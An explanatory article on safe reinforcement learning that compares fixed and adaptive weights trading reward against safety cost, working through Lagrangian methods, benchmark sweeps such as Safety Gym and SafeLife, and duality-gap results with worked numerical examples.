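# Weighting reward against safety in safe reinforcement learning: fixed and adaptive weights

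## Reward, cost and the weight between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer supplies the reward as a number after every step. The agent gradually learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every situation it may meet. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some ways of earning reward do harm. For example, a robot arm that assembles parts quickly may also hit the person standing next to it. Researchers usually add a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events, and look for a policy that earns high reward while keeping the cost low. In most tasks worth studying, lowering the cost also lowers the reward, so the training procedure needs a safety weight, written λ, that sets how much reward a unit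 of cost is worth.

### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

Much of the evidence on safety weights comes from one family of simulated tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite in which robots move through cluttered spaces. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged it.

In the task PointGoal1, a simple robot called Point has to reach a marked goal on a flat plane. It can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Each time it arrives, the goal moves to a new random place, and this continues for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward at each step is (D_last − D_now)β, where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a constant, and the robot gets a bonus each time it reaches the goal. The return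 is the total reward over the episode.

The floor has eight circular hazards. The robot can drive through them, so the quickest route to the goal may well cross one. In Ray and colleagues' default setting, every step with an unsafe contact costs 1 and every other step costs 0. (Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page documents a cost that grows as the robot nears the hazard's centre.) The total over an episode is the episode cost, and the cost limit, d, is the highest average episode cost the designer will accept. Ji and colleagues set d at 25, which under the 0-or-1 rule allows an average of 25 steps in 1,000 inside a hazard. When they trained the robot on reward alone, it reached an average return of 26.32 with an episode cost of 48.20, nearly twice the limit.

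Goal is one of the navigation tasks, as are Button (press the highlighted button), Push (move a box to a goal) and Circle (run along a circle without crossing certain walls). Most navigation tasks come in levels. Level 0 has no hazards, while level 2 of Goal has ten hazards and ten fragile vases. In the velocity tasks, simulated walking robots earn reward for moving fast but incur cost when they exceed a speed limit.

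### From a limit to a single objective

The formal version of such a task is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit. Write J_R(π) for the average return of policy π and J_C(π) for its average episode cost. The problem is then:

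maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Both quantities are averages over many episodes, so a policy can meet the cost limit while far exceeding it in a single episode. For example, a policy that avoids every hazard in nine episodes and spends 250 steps inside hazards in the tenth exactly meets a limit of 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint, some of which forbid any violation at any step. Some problems need this stricter kind, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that a single excess of torque can damage beyond repair. The average-cost version is still among the most popular, partly because cost adds up over an episode just as reward does, so the two can be combined in one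 sum.

That sum is the Lagrangian, a standard device of constrained optimisation:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. Suppose we choose, for each policy, the nonnegative λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ without bound pushes L towards minus infinity. If the policy keeps within the limit, λ = 0 gives the smallest L, which is just the return. Finding the policy that maximizes this smallest L therefore solves the original problem, which is to find the policy with the highest return among those that respect the limit.

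Training methods instead hold λ fixed while they improve the policy, and may adjust it afterwards. With λ fixed, the term λd, where d is the cost limit, is the same for every policy and drops out. Kushwaha and colleagues show that this leaves ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalised reward of r − λc at every step, where r is the reward and c the cost. A designer who fixes λ therefore needs d only after training, to judge the result.

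Ji and colleagues' results for PointGoal1 can be used to estimate which policy a given λ would favour. The policy trained on reward alone had a return of 26.32 and a cost of 48.20. TRPO-Lagrangian, a safe method that adjusts its own weight, had a return of 18.99 and a cost of 22.87. If a policy's score is its return minus λ times its cost, then with λ = 0.1 the reward-only policy scores 21.50 and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy 16.70, so training should favour cutting through hazards. With λ = 1 the scores are −21.88 and −3.88, so training should favour the safer policy. The two policies score equally when λ is about 0.29, which is the difference in return (7.33) divided by the difference in cost (25.33).

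λ is measured in units of return per unit of cost, so its effect depends on the scale of both. On the velocity task with the four-legged Ant robot, the same two methods reached returns of 5,899.64 and 3,157.40 at costs of 943.57 and 3.63. The safer method scores higher there only when λ exceeds about 2.9, which is ten times the threshold on PointGoal1. A weight of 1 therefore penalises cost heavily on PointGoal1 but still favours the method that lets the Ant speed.

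### Where the weight enters training

Most current methods train an actor and critics side by side. The actor is the policy itself, usually a neural network; a critic is a network that predicts how things will go from a given state if the policy carries on. Safe methods need two critics, one for the reward still to come and one for the cost still to come. From each, the algorithm computes an advantage: how much an action's expected outcome differs from the policy's average outcome in that state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes the cost advantage as A_C = Q_C − V_C, the expected future cost after the action minus the average for the state, so a positive value marks an action more dangerous than usual. The actor learns from the combination:

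A = A_R − λA_C

Suppose a shortcut across a hazard has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. With λ = 0.5, the combined advantage is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so training makes the shortcut more likely, but raising λ to 1 lowers the combined advantage to −1, and training then makes it less likely.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual base for these methods, gathers a batch of experience with the current policy, then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy by removing any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent.

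Real code differs slightly from the formula. The *Lagrangian Methods* page for OmniSafe, an open-source library, shows a loss that clips the reward term, adds λ times an unclipped cost term, and divides the sum by 1 + λ. Cost therefore gets half the emphasis at λ = 1 and nine tenths at λ = 9. The division keeps the loss from growing with λ but doesn't change λ itself. Methods that learn from stored experience have the same structure. As *SGPC* (2026) describes them, the actor minimises −Q_r + λQ_c, where Q_r and Q_c are the critics' estimates of future reward and future cost.

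The same code often contains another pair of weights that is easy to mistake for λ. Training a critic means reducing its prediction errors, and a programmer who trains the actor and critics with one optimiser has to add those errors to the actor's loss. A blog post, *Optimizer Architecture in Stable-Baselines3 for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total as L = L_policy + w₁L_reward + w₂L_cost, where the last two terms are the critics' prediction errors. A designer who raises w₂ to make a robot safer may get better predictions of cost, but this does not make each unit of cost count for more, because λ appears only inside L_policy.

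These weights can still cause problems if the actor and critics share layers of one network. The post's author warns that rare violations with large costs can then produce gradients that overwhelm all the others. OmniSafe updates the policy and each critic separately. The post's author kept a shared network, made the cost critic's learning rate about three times the others', and reports a large improvement on two Goal tasks with five random seeds. That is thin evidence for the particular setting, but it fits the more general point that a robot may exceed its limit because the cost critic is wrong, even when λ is not at fault.

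### A slope and a point

Every possible policy can be plotted as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical. The upper edge of these points is the Pareto frontier, the set of policies whose return can't be raised without also raising cost. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) traced this frontier for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks by training policies under a range of fixed weights.

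A cost limit picks out a point on the frontier: go along to cost d and read off the best return. A weight picks out a slope. If R(C) is the best return available at cost C, the agent maximises R(C) − λC, and at a smooth maximum

dR/dC = λ

The agent gains exactly λ units of return from the last unit of cost it accepts. The 0.29 for PointGoal1 approximates this rate with the slope of a straight line between two policies. If the frontier dents inwards, the correspondence fails, and no weight makes a policy inside the dent the best one.

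The slope also measures restrictiveness, the return lost when the limit tightens by one unit. On the Circle task, Spoor and colleagues found a steep frontier below a cost of about 20 and a much flatter one above it. Tightening the limit from 150 to 140 should therefore lose little return, and tightening it from 20 to 10 should lose a lot. Their code first rescales the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, so λ = 1 always means an even balance, and their values of λ are not slopes in raw units. Anyone moving a weight between codebases has to check for this rescaling.

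A designer who knows the acceptable cost but has to supply a weight needs to know the frontier's slope at that cost before training has shown where the frontier lies. Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties because nothing converts a desired level of safety into the right weight in a way one could check beforehand. OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

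Ray and colleagues also prefer a limit because, they argue, safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A weighted sum with a fixed λ has no such point, so reducing the cost from 5 to 0 is worth 5λ of return even if it makes nobody safer. When the limit is loose, the right weight is zero. For example, the policy trained on reward alone would already meet a limit of d = 60 on PointGoal1.

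The argument applies better to a speed limit than to a count of collisions. If 25 steps among hazards are acceptable, 5 are presumably better, but the agent gets no credit for staying further below the limit. Choosing a limit also still requires a value judgement, and Spoor and colleagues observe that people often set it arbitrarily, without looking at how restrictive it is. However, a limit such as "25 unsafe steps per episode" is in a unit that an outsider can understand without having seen the reward function.

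There are three broad ways to set the weight λ. The designer can choose it by hand, train, check the resulting cost and try again. A rule can instead adjust it during training, raising it when the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost is below d, in which case λ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. The designer can also replace the single running weight with another mechanism. For example, Constrained Policy Optimization, one of the methods in Ray and colleagues' benchmark, builds the limit into each policy update and computes a new penalty coefficient from scratch each time.

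## Fixed weights and how sharply results depend on them

With a fixed weight, the designer chooses λ before training, and the program multiplies cost by that number in every update. The practice is old but still used. For example, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) scores a medical treatment as its outcome minus a fixed penalty times its harm rate, the probability that the patient does worse than under a reference treatment.

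Their introductory example has four patients, each of whom can have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30 and an average harm rate of 1/2, while surgery followed by medication gives 29 and 1/4. The second operation therefore adds 0.25 per patient to the outcome and carries a harm rate of 1/2, so it is worth doing only if the penalty λ is below 0.5. Someone who knew all these numbers could predict exactly how a given λ would affect the choice. In most reinforcement learning, however, the agent has to discover the rewards by trial and error while already being penalized for harm, so λ affects both what it discovers and which option it prefers.

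### From the first update to the last

The Ant-Circle task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the mechanism. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, earns reward for running round a circle of radius 10. It incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends more than 3 units to the left or right of the centre. About four fifths of the circle lies outside the safe strip in the middle, but the ant can still earn reward at no cost by running a narrow loop within the strip.

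An ant that moves round the centre at distance r and speed v receives a reward of vr/(1 + |r − 10|) per step. At speed 1, the reward is 0.1 at a distance of 1, 0.375 at a distance of 3, and 10 at a distance of 10, which is on the circle.

During the first updates, the ant moves almost at random. If it stays near the centre, neither reward nor cost varies much between actions, so λ hardly matters. Once it can walk, it starts to leave the strip. A step just outside may earn a reward of only 0.375, which becomes −0.625 after subtracting the weighted cost with λ = 1, and −4.625 with λ = 5. On the out-of-bounds parts of the circle, the same step would earn 10, leaving 9 or 5 after the subtraction. But the reward critic learns from what the ant has already experienced, so it can't credit an early step with rewards the ant has never reached.

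With a heavy weight, the updates make such steps less likely. The next batch of experience contains less movement and less reward, so the reward critic has even less to learn from. The agent can end up standing still, even though the loop inside the strip would earn more reward.

If the ant gets past this stage, λ may instead be too small. Doubling the ant's speed doubles its reward per step on the circle, but the penalty for being out of bounds stays at λ. A fixed weight that kept a slow ant inside the strip may therefore fail to restrain a fast one. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar problem even in a comparison method that adjusts its weight during training. The ant roughly respected its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the weight could adjust.

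Skill can also make safety easier to achieve, since a robot that steers well can go round a hazard without losing much time. It is therefore hard to predict whether a given λ will become too weak or too strong. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observe only that the relative sizes of reward and cost can change considerably within one training run.

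### The same weight in different units

Suppose a programmer multiplies every reward by a constant ρ and leaves the costs alone. The objective becomes

ρJ_R − λJ_C = ρ[J_R − (λ/ρ)J_C]

The factor in front of the bracket does not change which policy is best. The problem is therefore equivalent to the original with a weight of λ/ρ, so doubling every reward halves the effective weight.

Changing the scale of the rewards can change which policy a fixed λ favours. The two PointGoal1 policies from the previous section score equally when λ is about 0.29, so λ = 0.4 favours the safer one. If the programmer doubles the rewards, the break-even point rises to about 0.58, and the same λ of 0.4 favours the policy trained on reward alone, even though the robot and the hazards have not changed.

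The definition of cost matters in the same way. If a benchmark's old version assigned a cost of 1 to each step in contact and its new version assigns 1 to each collision, the effective weight is divided by the average number of steps a contact lasts. Achiam and colleagues' fixed-penalty agents had λ times a "shaped" cost subtracted from their reward. The shaped cost is the ordinary cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 20 steps, so a λ of 5 can subtract up to 10 from the reward for one unsafe step. Readers can make little use of a published λ unless they know how reward and cost were measured.

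### Rescaling by gradient size

Stooke and colleagues proposed using gradients to remove the dependence on units. The gradient of return, ∇J_R, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises return fastest, and its length (or norm) measures how fast. The gradient of cost, ∇J_C, is defined the same way.

They first divide the objective by 1 + λ, as OmniSafe's code does. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the update direction is (1 − u)∇J_R − u∇J_C. They then multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two norms:

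(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

Suppose the reward gradient has norm 6, the cost gradient has norm 0.5, and λ = 1, so u = 0.5. Without β, the reward term has length 3 and the cost term 0.25, so the reward term is twelve times as long. With β = 12, both terms have length 3. Raising λ to 3 makes u = 0.75, which gives the reward term length 1.5 and the cost term 4.5. Multiplying all rewards by 10 then raises the reward norm to 60 and β to 120, but the cost term is still three times as long as the reward term, because β keeps the ratio of cost length to reward length equal to λ.

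Stooke and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, scaling the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs behaved very differently without β but almost identically with it. This test is evidence that rescaling removes the effect of units, but it doesn't directly show how a fixed weight would perform, because the multiplier was adaptive.

The rescaling makes the relative influence of reward and cost within one update comparable across tasks, but not the trade-off between return and harm. In raw units, the penalty on a unit of cost is λβ, which is 12 in the first example and changes whenever the gradients do. Two agents trained with λ = 1 on different tasks may therefore give up very different amounts of return to avoid one collision, and they may end at very different costs. The ratio β also becomes unreliable when a policy is so safe that a batch contains almost no cost,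 because its denominator is then close to zero.

With a fixed λ, training under this formula settles only when the two terms cancel, which requires them to have the same length. After rescaling, the lengths match only at λ = 1, unless the reward gradient is zero. In exact arithmetic, any λ below 1 therefore keeps raising return and any λ above 1 keeps lowering cost, while at λ = 1 training can settle at any point on a smooth Pareto frontier. Noise in the estimated gradients makes this dependence on λ less sharp, which may be why Spoor and colleagues could still trace frontiers with fixed weights in code that rescales. An adaptive multiplier avoids the problem because the cost limit determines where on the frontier the policy should stop.

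### Sweeps that jump from reckless to idle

The usual way to find a good fixed weight is a sweep, which involves training a new agent for each of several values and comparing the results. Sweeps from before 2025 are dated because they used small networks and older training methods, but they clearly show how a fixed weight can fail.

Achiam and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments on fixed weights. They trained agents on Ant-Circle using an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm, with fixed cost coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. At 1, the agents pursued reward and accumulated very high costs. At 5, they kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. Their own algorithm, CPO, which computes a new coefficient at each update, reached the intended trade-off.

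The loop inside the strip earns reward without entering the unsafe area, so earning nothing shouldn't be the best policy at either coefficient. The agents trained with a coefficient of 5 more likely failed at the early stage described above, when the penalty outweighs the little reward an unskilled ant can find. A value between 1 and 5 might have worked, but the sweep didn't include one.

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) studied side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal. SafeLife is a grid world that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for removing red dots or building patterns on blue squares. Fragile green patterns lie in the way and earn no points. To discourage damage, Wainwright and Eckersley deducted λ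 for every cell that departed from its starting state, apart from the goals and the agent's own cell, and gave it back if the agent restored the cell. They raised the penalty gradually during training, so it was fixed only after it reached its full value.

They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels. In the table, the first number is the share of the task completed, and the second is the damage to green patterns as a share of the maximum. "Spawners" are cells that keep producing new life at random.

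| Penalty λ | Build, static level | Remove, static level | Build, with spawners | Remove, with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | not tested | not tested |

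On the static levels, intermediate values of λ are usable. At λ = 1 the agents kept most of their performance and did noticeably less damage, though Wainwright and Eckersley still call their safety quite poor. On levels with spawners, performance collapses as λ rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The board changes by itself on these levels, so the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, and this seemingly random penalty obscures the reward. In a third kind of task, where the agent only had to find the exit, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64 per cent to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage.

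The penalty also caused damage because it measures the wrong thing, which changing λ can't correct. An agent can keep the board close to its starting state by destroying what the spawners produce, or the spawners themselves. In the removal task, disturbance of the spawners' yellow patterns rose from 0.09 without a penalty to 0.91 at λ = 0.5. An agent that leaves the spawners alone scores about 0.1.

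*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated SafeLife sweep on the website of Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking software, describes an even sharper threshold for removal with spawners. Below a λ of about 0.35, the exact value made little difference to performance or safety. Above it, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell almost to zero because the agent had stopped doing its task. No value in between worked well, because performance fell before safety improved, and over part of the range both were worse. Wainwright and Eckersley's agent still completed 70 per cent of a task of the same type at λ = 0.5, so the threshold seems to depend on the training set-up as well as the task.

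On pattern building, every agent in the Weights & Biases sweep scored worse than one that does nothing. The score is up to 75 points for reward plus up to 25 for speed, minus 200 times the side effects. The 200 is also a fixed weight, and with a smaller one, some of these agents might have beaten inaction.

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) ran a wider sweep of eight weights, from 0.00001 to 100, on five simulated robots with a limit on the average torque in their joints. No weight worked well on all five. The smallest weights gave scores of about 4,000 on Ant and 7,500 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, while a weight of 0.1 gave about 200 on Swimmer. When returns differ this much, the same λ can't be expected to strike the same balance between reward and safety on every robot.

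Hu and colleagues also saw costs fall early in training and then climb again as reward grew, even at weights of 1 and above. A fixed penalty could produce this pattern as the agent improves, but they attribute it to their training method. The method gathers experience from a population of agents selected for reward alone, so the learner trains on increasingly reckless behaviour. Both explanations fit the curves, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

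### More safety weight, more failures

A more recent sweep concerns a skidding car. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a driving policy in simulation for oversteer, in which the rear tyres lose their grip and the car turns further than the driver intends. The car has to recover on a slippery road while avoiding up to two obstacles. At each step the reward adds up three terms:

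- a safety term, with weight 0.8, that grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge;
- a progress term, with weight 0.2, for moving forwards;
- an auxiliary term, with weight 0.2, for staying near the original path, accelerating gently, keeping the sideways slip small and steering smoothly.

The car also gets 50 points for ending the skid safely and loses 50 for a collision, a spin or leaving the road. The safety weight here multiplies a reward for distance rather than the penalty for cost used in earlier examples, but it sets the same kind of balance.

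With these weights the policy succeeded in 81.8 per cent of 500 test runs. Lee and Kong then changed one weight at a time, retrained, and tested each policy in 100 runs. The success rate was 78 per cent when they lowered the safety weight to 0.4 and 65 per cent when they raised it to 1.2. Success means regaining control without hitting anything, so the policy with the highest safety weight was the least safe of the three. Lee and Kong suggest that it was too cautious for the abrupt manoeuvres that recovery requires.

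The drop to 65 per cent is larger than chance variation between test runs would explain, but chance could explain the difference between 78 and 81.8, since 100 runs leave a standard error of about 4 points. Lee and Kong seem to have trained only one policy for each changed setting, so some of the drop could still come from an unlucky training run. In 87 of the 91 failures at the standard setting, the obstacles blocked the car's path completely, which puts the best possible result near 82.6 per cent. The standard setting was already so close to this limit that the sweep could hardly show anything except harm.

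The auxiliary weight mattered more than the safety weight. Halving the auxiliary weight to 0.1 cut the success rate to 38 per cent, presumably because the policy then had too little incentive to keep the car stable. Safety in this reward function depends on several terms, including the auxiliary one.

### When a sweep comes out flat

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, report a seemingly opposite result. They simulated tutoring software that is rewarded for keeping students engaged, and they wanted to prevent it from engaging students without teaching them anything. In their larger setting, with 25 concepts to learn, they tried fixed coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 5. At every value, the average return was 34.79 and an index of engagement without learning was 70.52.

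An agent trained without the penalty had the same two results, so the penalty had no effect at any of the coefficients tested. Olukola and Rahimi's own method, which restricts the lessons the agent may choose and adjusts its weights during training, did improve behaviour, lowering the index to 39.16.

Olukola and Rahimi explain that the extra term equals the coefficient times the student's gain in mastery at each step. With 25 concepts this gain is close to zero, so multiplying it by 5 instead of 0.05 still gives almost nothing. That makes sense, but elsewhere they define the term as a direct deduction of costs, and those costs were not small. In a setting with 15 concepts, the discounted cost for engagement without learning was 27.14, against a return of 34.64. Subtracting such a cost at full weight should affect the results, yet the penalised agents again matched the unpenalised ones to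 the last reported digit, in both average and spread. Olukola and Rahimi say they checked that the term was active, but it seems unlikely to have had much influence on training, and the result is poor evidence that agents are generally robust to the choice of λ.

The same paper contains a toy task in which a tiny change in the weight can reverse the best choice. The agent takes a single action. One option earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the other earns 0.6 at no cost. With a fixed weight λ on cost, the first option is worth 1 − λ, so the best choice switches at λ = 0.4. The agent should always take the harmful option at λ = 0.39 and never take it at λ = 0.41. If the safe option earned 0.7, the switch would come at λ = 0.3.

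Sweeping the weight from 0.05 to 0.2 on this task would show no sensitivity, nor would sweeping it from 0.5 to 5. Whether results look sensitive depends partly on which values the researcher tries.

How sharply behaviour changes with λ also depends on the choices open to the agent. An agent with only two strategies has to jump from one to the other, whereas a robot that can pass a hazard at any distance can move gradually farther from it as λ rises. Difficulties in learning can add a jump even where the available policies form a smooth range, as probably happened on Ant-Circle. When the agent's actions barely affect the penalty, λ has no visible effect if the penalty is tiny, as Olukola and Rahimi describe, but even a modest λ can ruin training if the penalty is large and erratic, as in SafeLife with spawners.

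If results stay much the same across a sweep of the weight λ, two checks are needed before concluding that the weight is unimportant. The first is to compare these results with those at λ = 0. If they match, the second is to raise λ until behaviour changes. If behaviour never changes, the fault is probably in the cost signal or the code.

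## When no fixed weight yields the best safe policy

A sweep over the weight λ can fail even when the code is correct and the agent learns perfectly. Some policies that respect the cost limit don't get the highest score at any λ, so trying more values won't find them.

### Three policies and a limit of 25

Suppose a robot has only three policies, and the limit on episode cost is 25. Policy A avoids every hazard and has a return of 10 and a cost of 0. Policy B cuts through a few hazards and has a return of 13 and a cost of 25. Policy C drives straight at the goal and has a return of 20 and a cost of 50. C exceeds the limit, so B is the best single policy within it.

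With a fixed weight λ, the scores are 10 for A, 13 − 25λ for B and 20 − 50λ for C. C scores higher than A when λ is below 0.2 and lower when λ is above 0.2. B beats A only when λ is below 0.12 and beats C only when λ is above 0.28, so no fixed λ gives B the highest score.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.5 | 15 | C |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | A and C tie |
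| 0.3 | 10 | 5.5 | 5 | A |

As λ passes 0.2, the winning policy's cost drops from 50 to 0, skipping 25. A sweep would show the same jump from reckless to idle as on Ant-Circle, although here the agent has no difficulty learning. On a plot of return against cost, the straight line from A to C passes through a return of 15 at cost 25. B lies 2 below that line, so no fixed λ selects it. If B's return were 16, it would lie above the line, and any λ between 0.16 and 0.24 would select it. If its return were 15.1, only a λ between 0.196 and 0.204 would select it, and most sweeps would miss that range.

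The designer can get a higher average return than B's by tossing a coin before each episode and running A on heads and C on tails. This mixture has an average return of 15 and an average cost of 25, so it meets the CMDP's limit on average cost, but half its episodes cost 50. If one such episode can wreck the robot, B is the better choice despite its lower return. "The best safe policy" can therefore mean either B or the mixture, and a fixed weight on cost does not reliably produce either one.

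### Zero duality gap

Even a weight that selects the wrong policy gives some information about how much return is possible within the limit. For each λ, define the dual function as the highest value of the Lagrangian:

D(λ) = max over π of [J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

For a policy within the limit, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so subtracting λ(J_C(π) − d) from the return cannot lower it. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the limit, and its minimum is the tightest such bound. In the example, D(λ) is the largest of 10 + 25λ for A, 13 for B and 20 − 25λ for C. It falls from 20 at λ = 0 to its minimum of 15 at λ = 0.2, then rises.

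The duality gap is the difference between this lowest value and the best return possible within the limit. If the robot has to use one of the three policies, the gap is 15 − 13 = 2. If it may toss a coin to choose between policies, the best return is 15 and the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for any discounted CMDP under three conditions. The rewards and costs must be bounded. At least one policy must meet every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), as A does here by 25. The designer must also be free to choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random.

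Their proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, some randomising policy has the average of their frequencies, and so the average of their returns and costs. Every point on the straight line between two achievable points is therefore achievable too, so the frontier cannot curve inwards.

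A neural network can't represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how far the network's action probabilities may be from the ideal ones and γ is the discount factor. The loss is therefore small if the network comes close enough, though at γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies ε by a factor of 100. They also concede that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A network that outputs a single bell curve can't represent a policy of steering left or right with equal probability but never straight ahead, so a gap may remain.

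The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the designer knows only the range a transition probability lies in and plans for the worst case. The gap in this example is positive unless the range is a single value.

### The right value and the wrong policy

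Paternain and colleagues conclude from their theorem that weights and limits trace the same Pareto frontier. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019), a related paper on staying inside a safe region, draws the same conclusion but adds that the relation between weights and limits is not simple. The correspondence can be weak. In the robot example, once coin tosses are allowed, the frontier is the straight line from A to C, and the whole line corresponds to the single weight λ = 0.2. Every mixture on the line gets the same score at that weight, so training may return the even mixture, but it may equally return A, or C, which is at twice the limit.

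*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every solution of the constrained problem is among the policies that score highest at the optimal λ, but that other policies may tie with them. Such ties are to be expected because a constrained Markov decision process often has only solutions that randomise. The weighted problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so it always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. When all the constrained solutions randomise, this policy scores as high as they do at the optimal λ but does not solve the constrained problem.

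One example is a monitoring task with three places. From the base, R₀, the agent must go to R₁ or R₂. From R₁ or R₂, it can either stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

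Suppose we replace the two requirements with fixed weights, so that a step at the base earns 1, a step in R₁ earns λ₁ and a step in R₂ earns λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R₁ and R₂. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to the place with that weight and stays. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same, so the reward does not distinguish between policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that no fixed weighting can.

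Choosing better reward terms does not remove this limitation. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) considers a wider class of goals, defined by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, which includes constrained problems. The paper shows that no fixed reward based only on the current state and action can capture the whole class.

### Carrying the weight into deployment

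Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers, λ, part of the state. During training, the agent receives the state together with randomly drawn values of λ and learns the best behaviour for each combination. The multipliers are adjusted only once the agent is in use. They start at zero, and after every block of steps, each one rises if the agent has fallen short of the corresponding requirement and falls if the agent has exceeded it.

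Applied to the robot, with one episode per block, the rule could be

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.01 × (episode cost − 25))

At λ = 0 the robot runs C, which has a cost of 50 and raises λ to 0.25. Because λ is now above 0.2, the robot runs A next, which has a cost of 0 and brings λ back to 0. The robot keeps alternating between C and A indefinitely, with an average return of 15 and an average cost of 25. This sequence is the solution, although neither policy is on its own. The multiplier keeps a record of past cost above the limit, which an agent with a fixed weight lacks.

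Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one and that the average reward comes within a margin of the best possible, which shrinks with the step size (0.01 in the rule above). They also tested the method on a square map where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. However, the rule has to keep running after training, because stopping it at any moment leaves the robot with A or C.

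Half the robot's episodes still have a cost of 50. To limit the cost of every episode, a designer can instead add the remaining budget to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once an episode's cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 25 per episode, A scores 10, B scores 13 and C scores minus infinity, so training selects B.

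Another approach is to break the tie by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, so that each weight λ has a single best policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this, following earlier work, in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They object that the usual guarantees for adaptive weights hold for a mixture of all the policies produced during training. Using the mixture requires storing every policy and drawing one at random, and the one drawn may badly exceed the limit.

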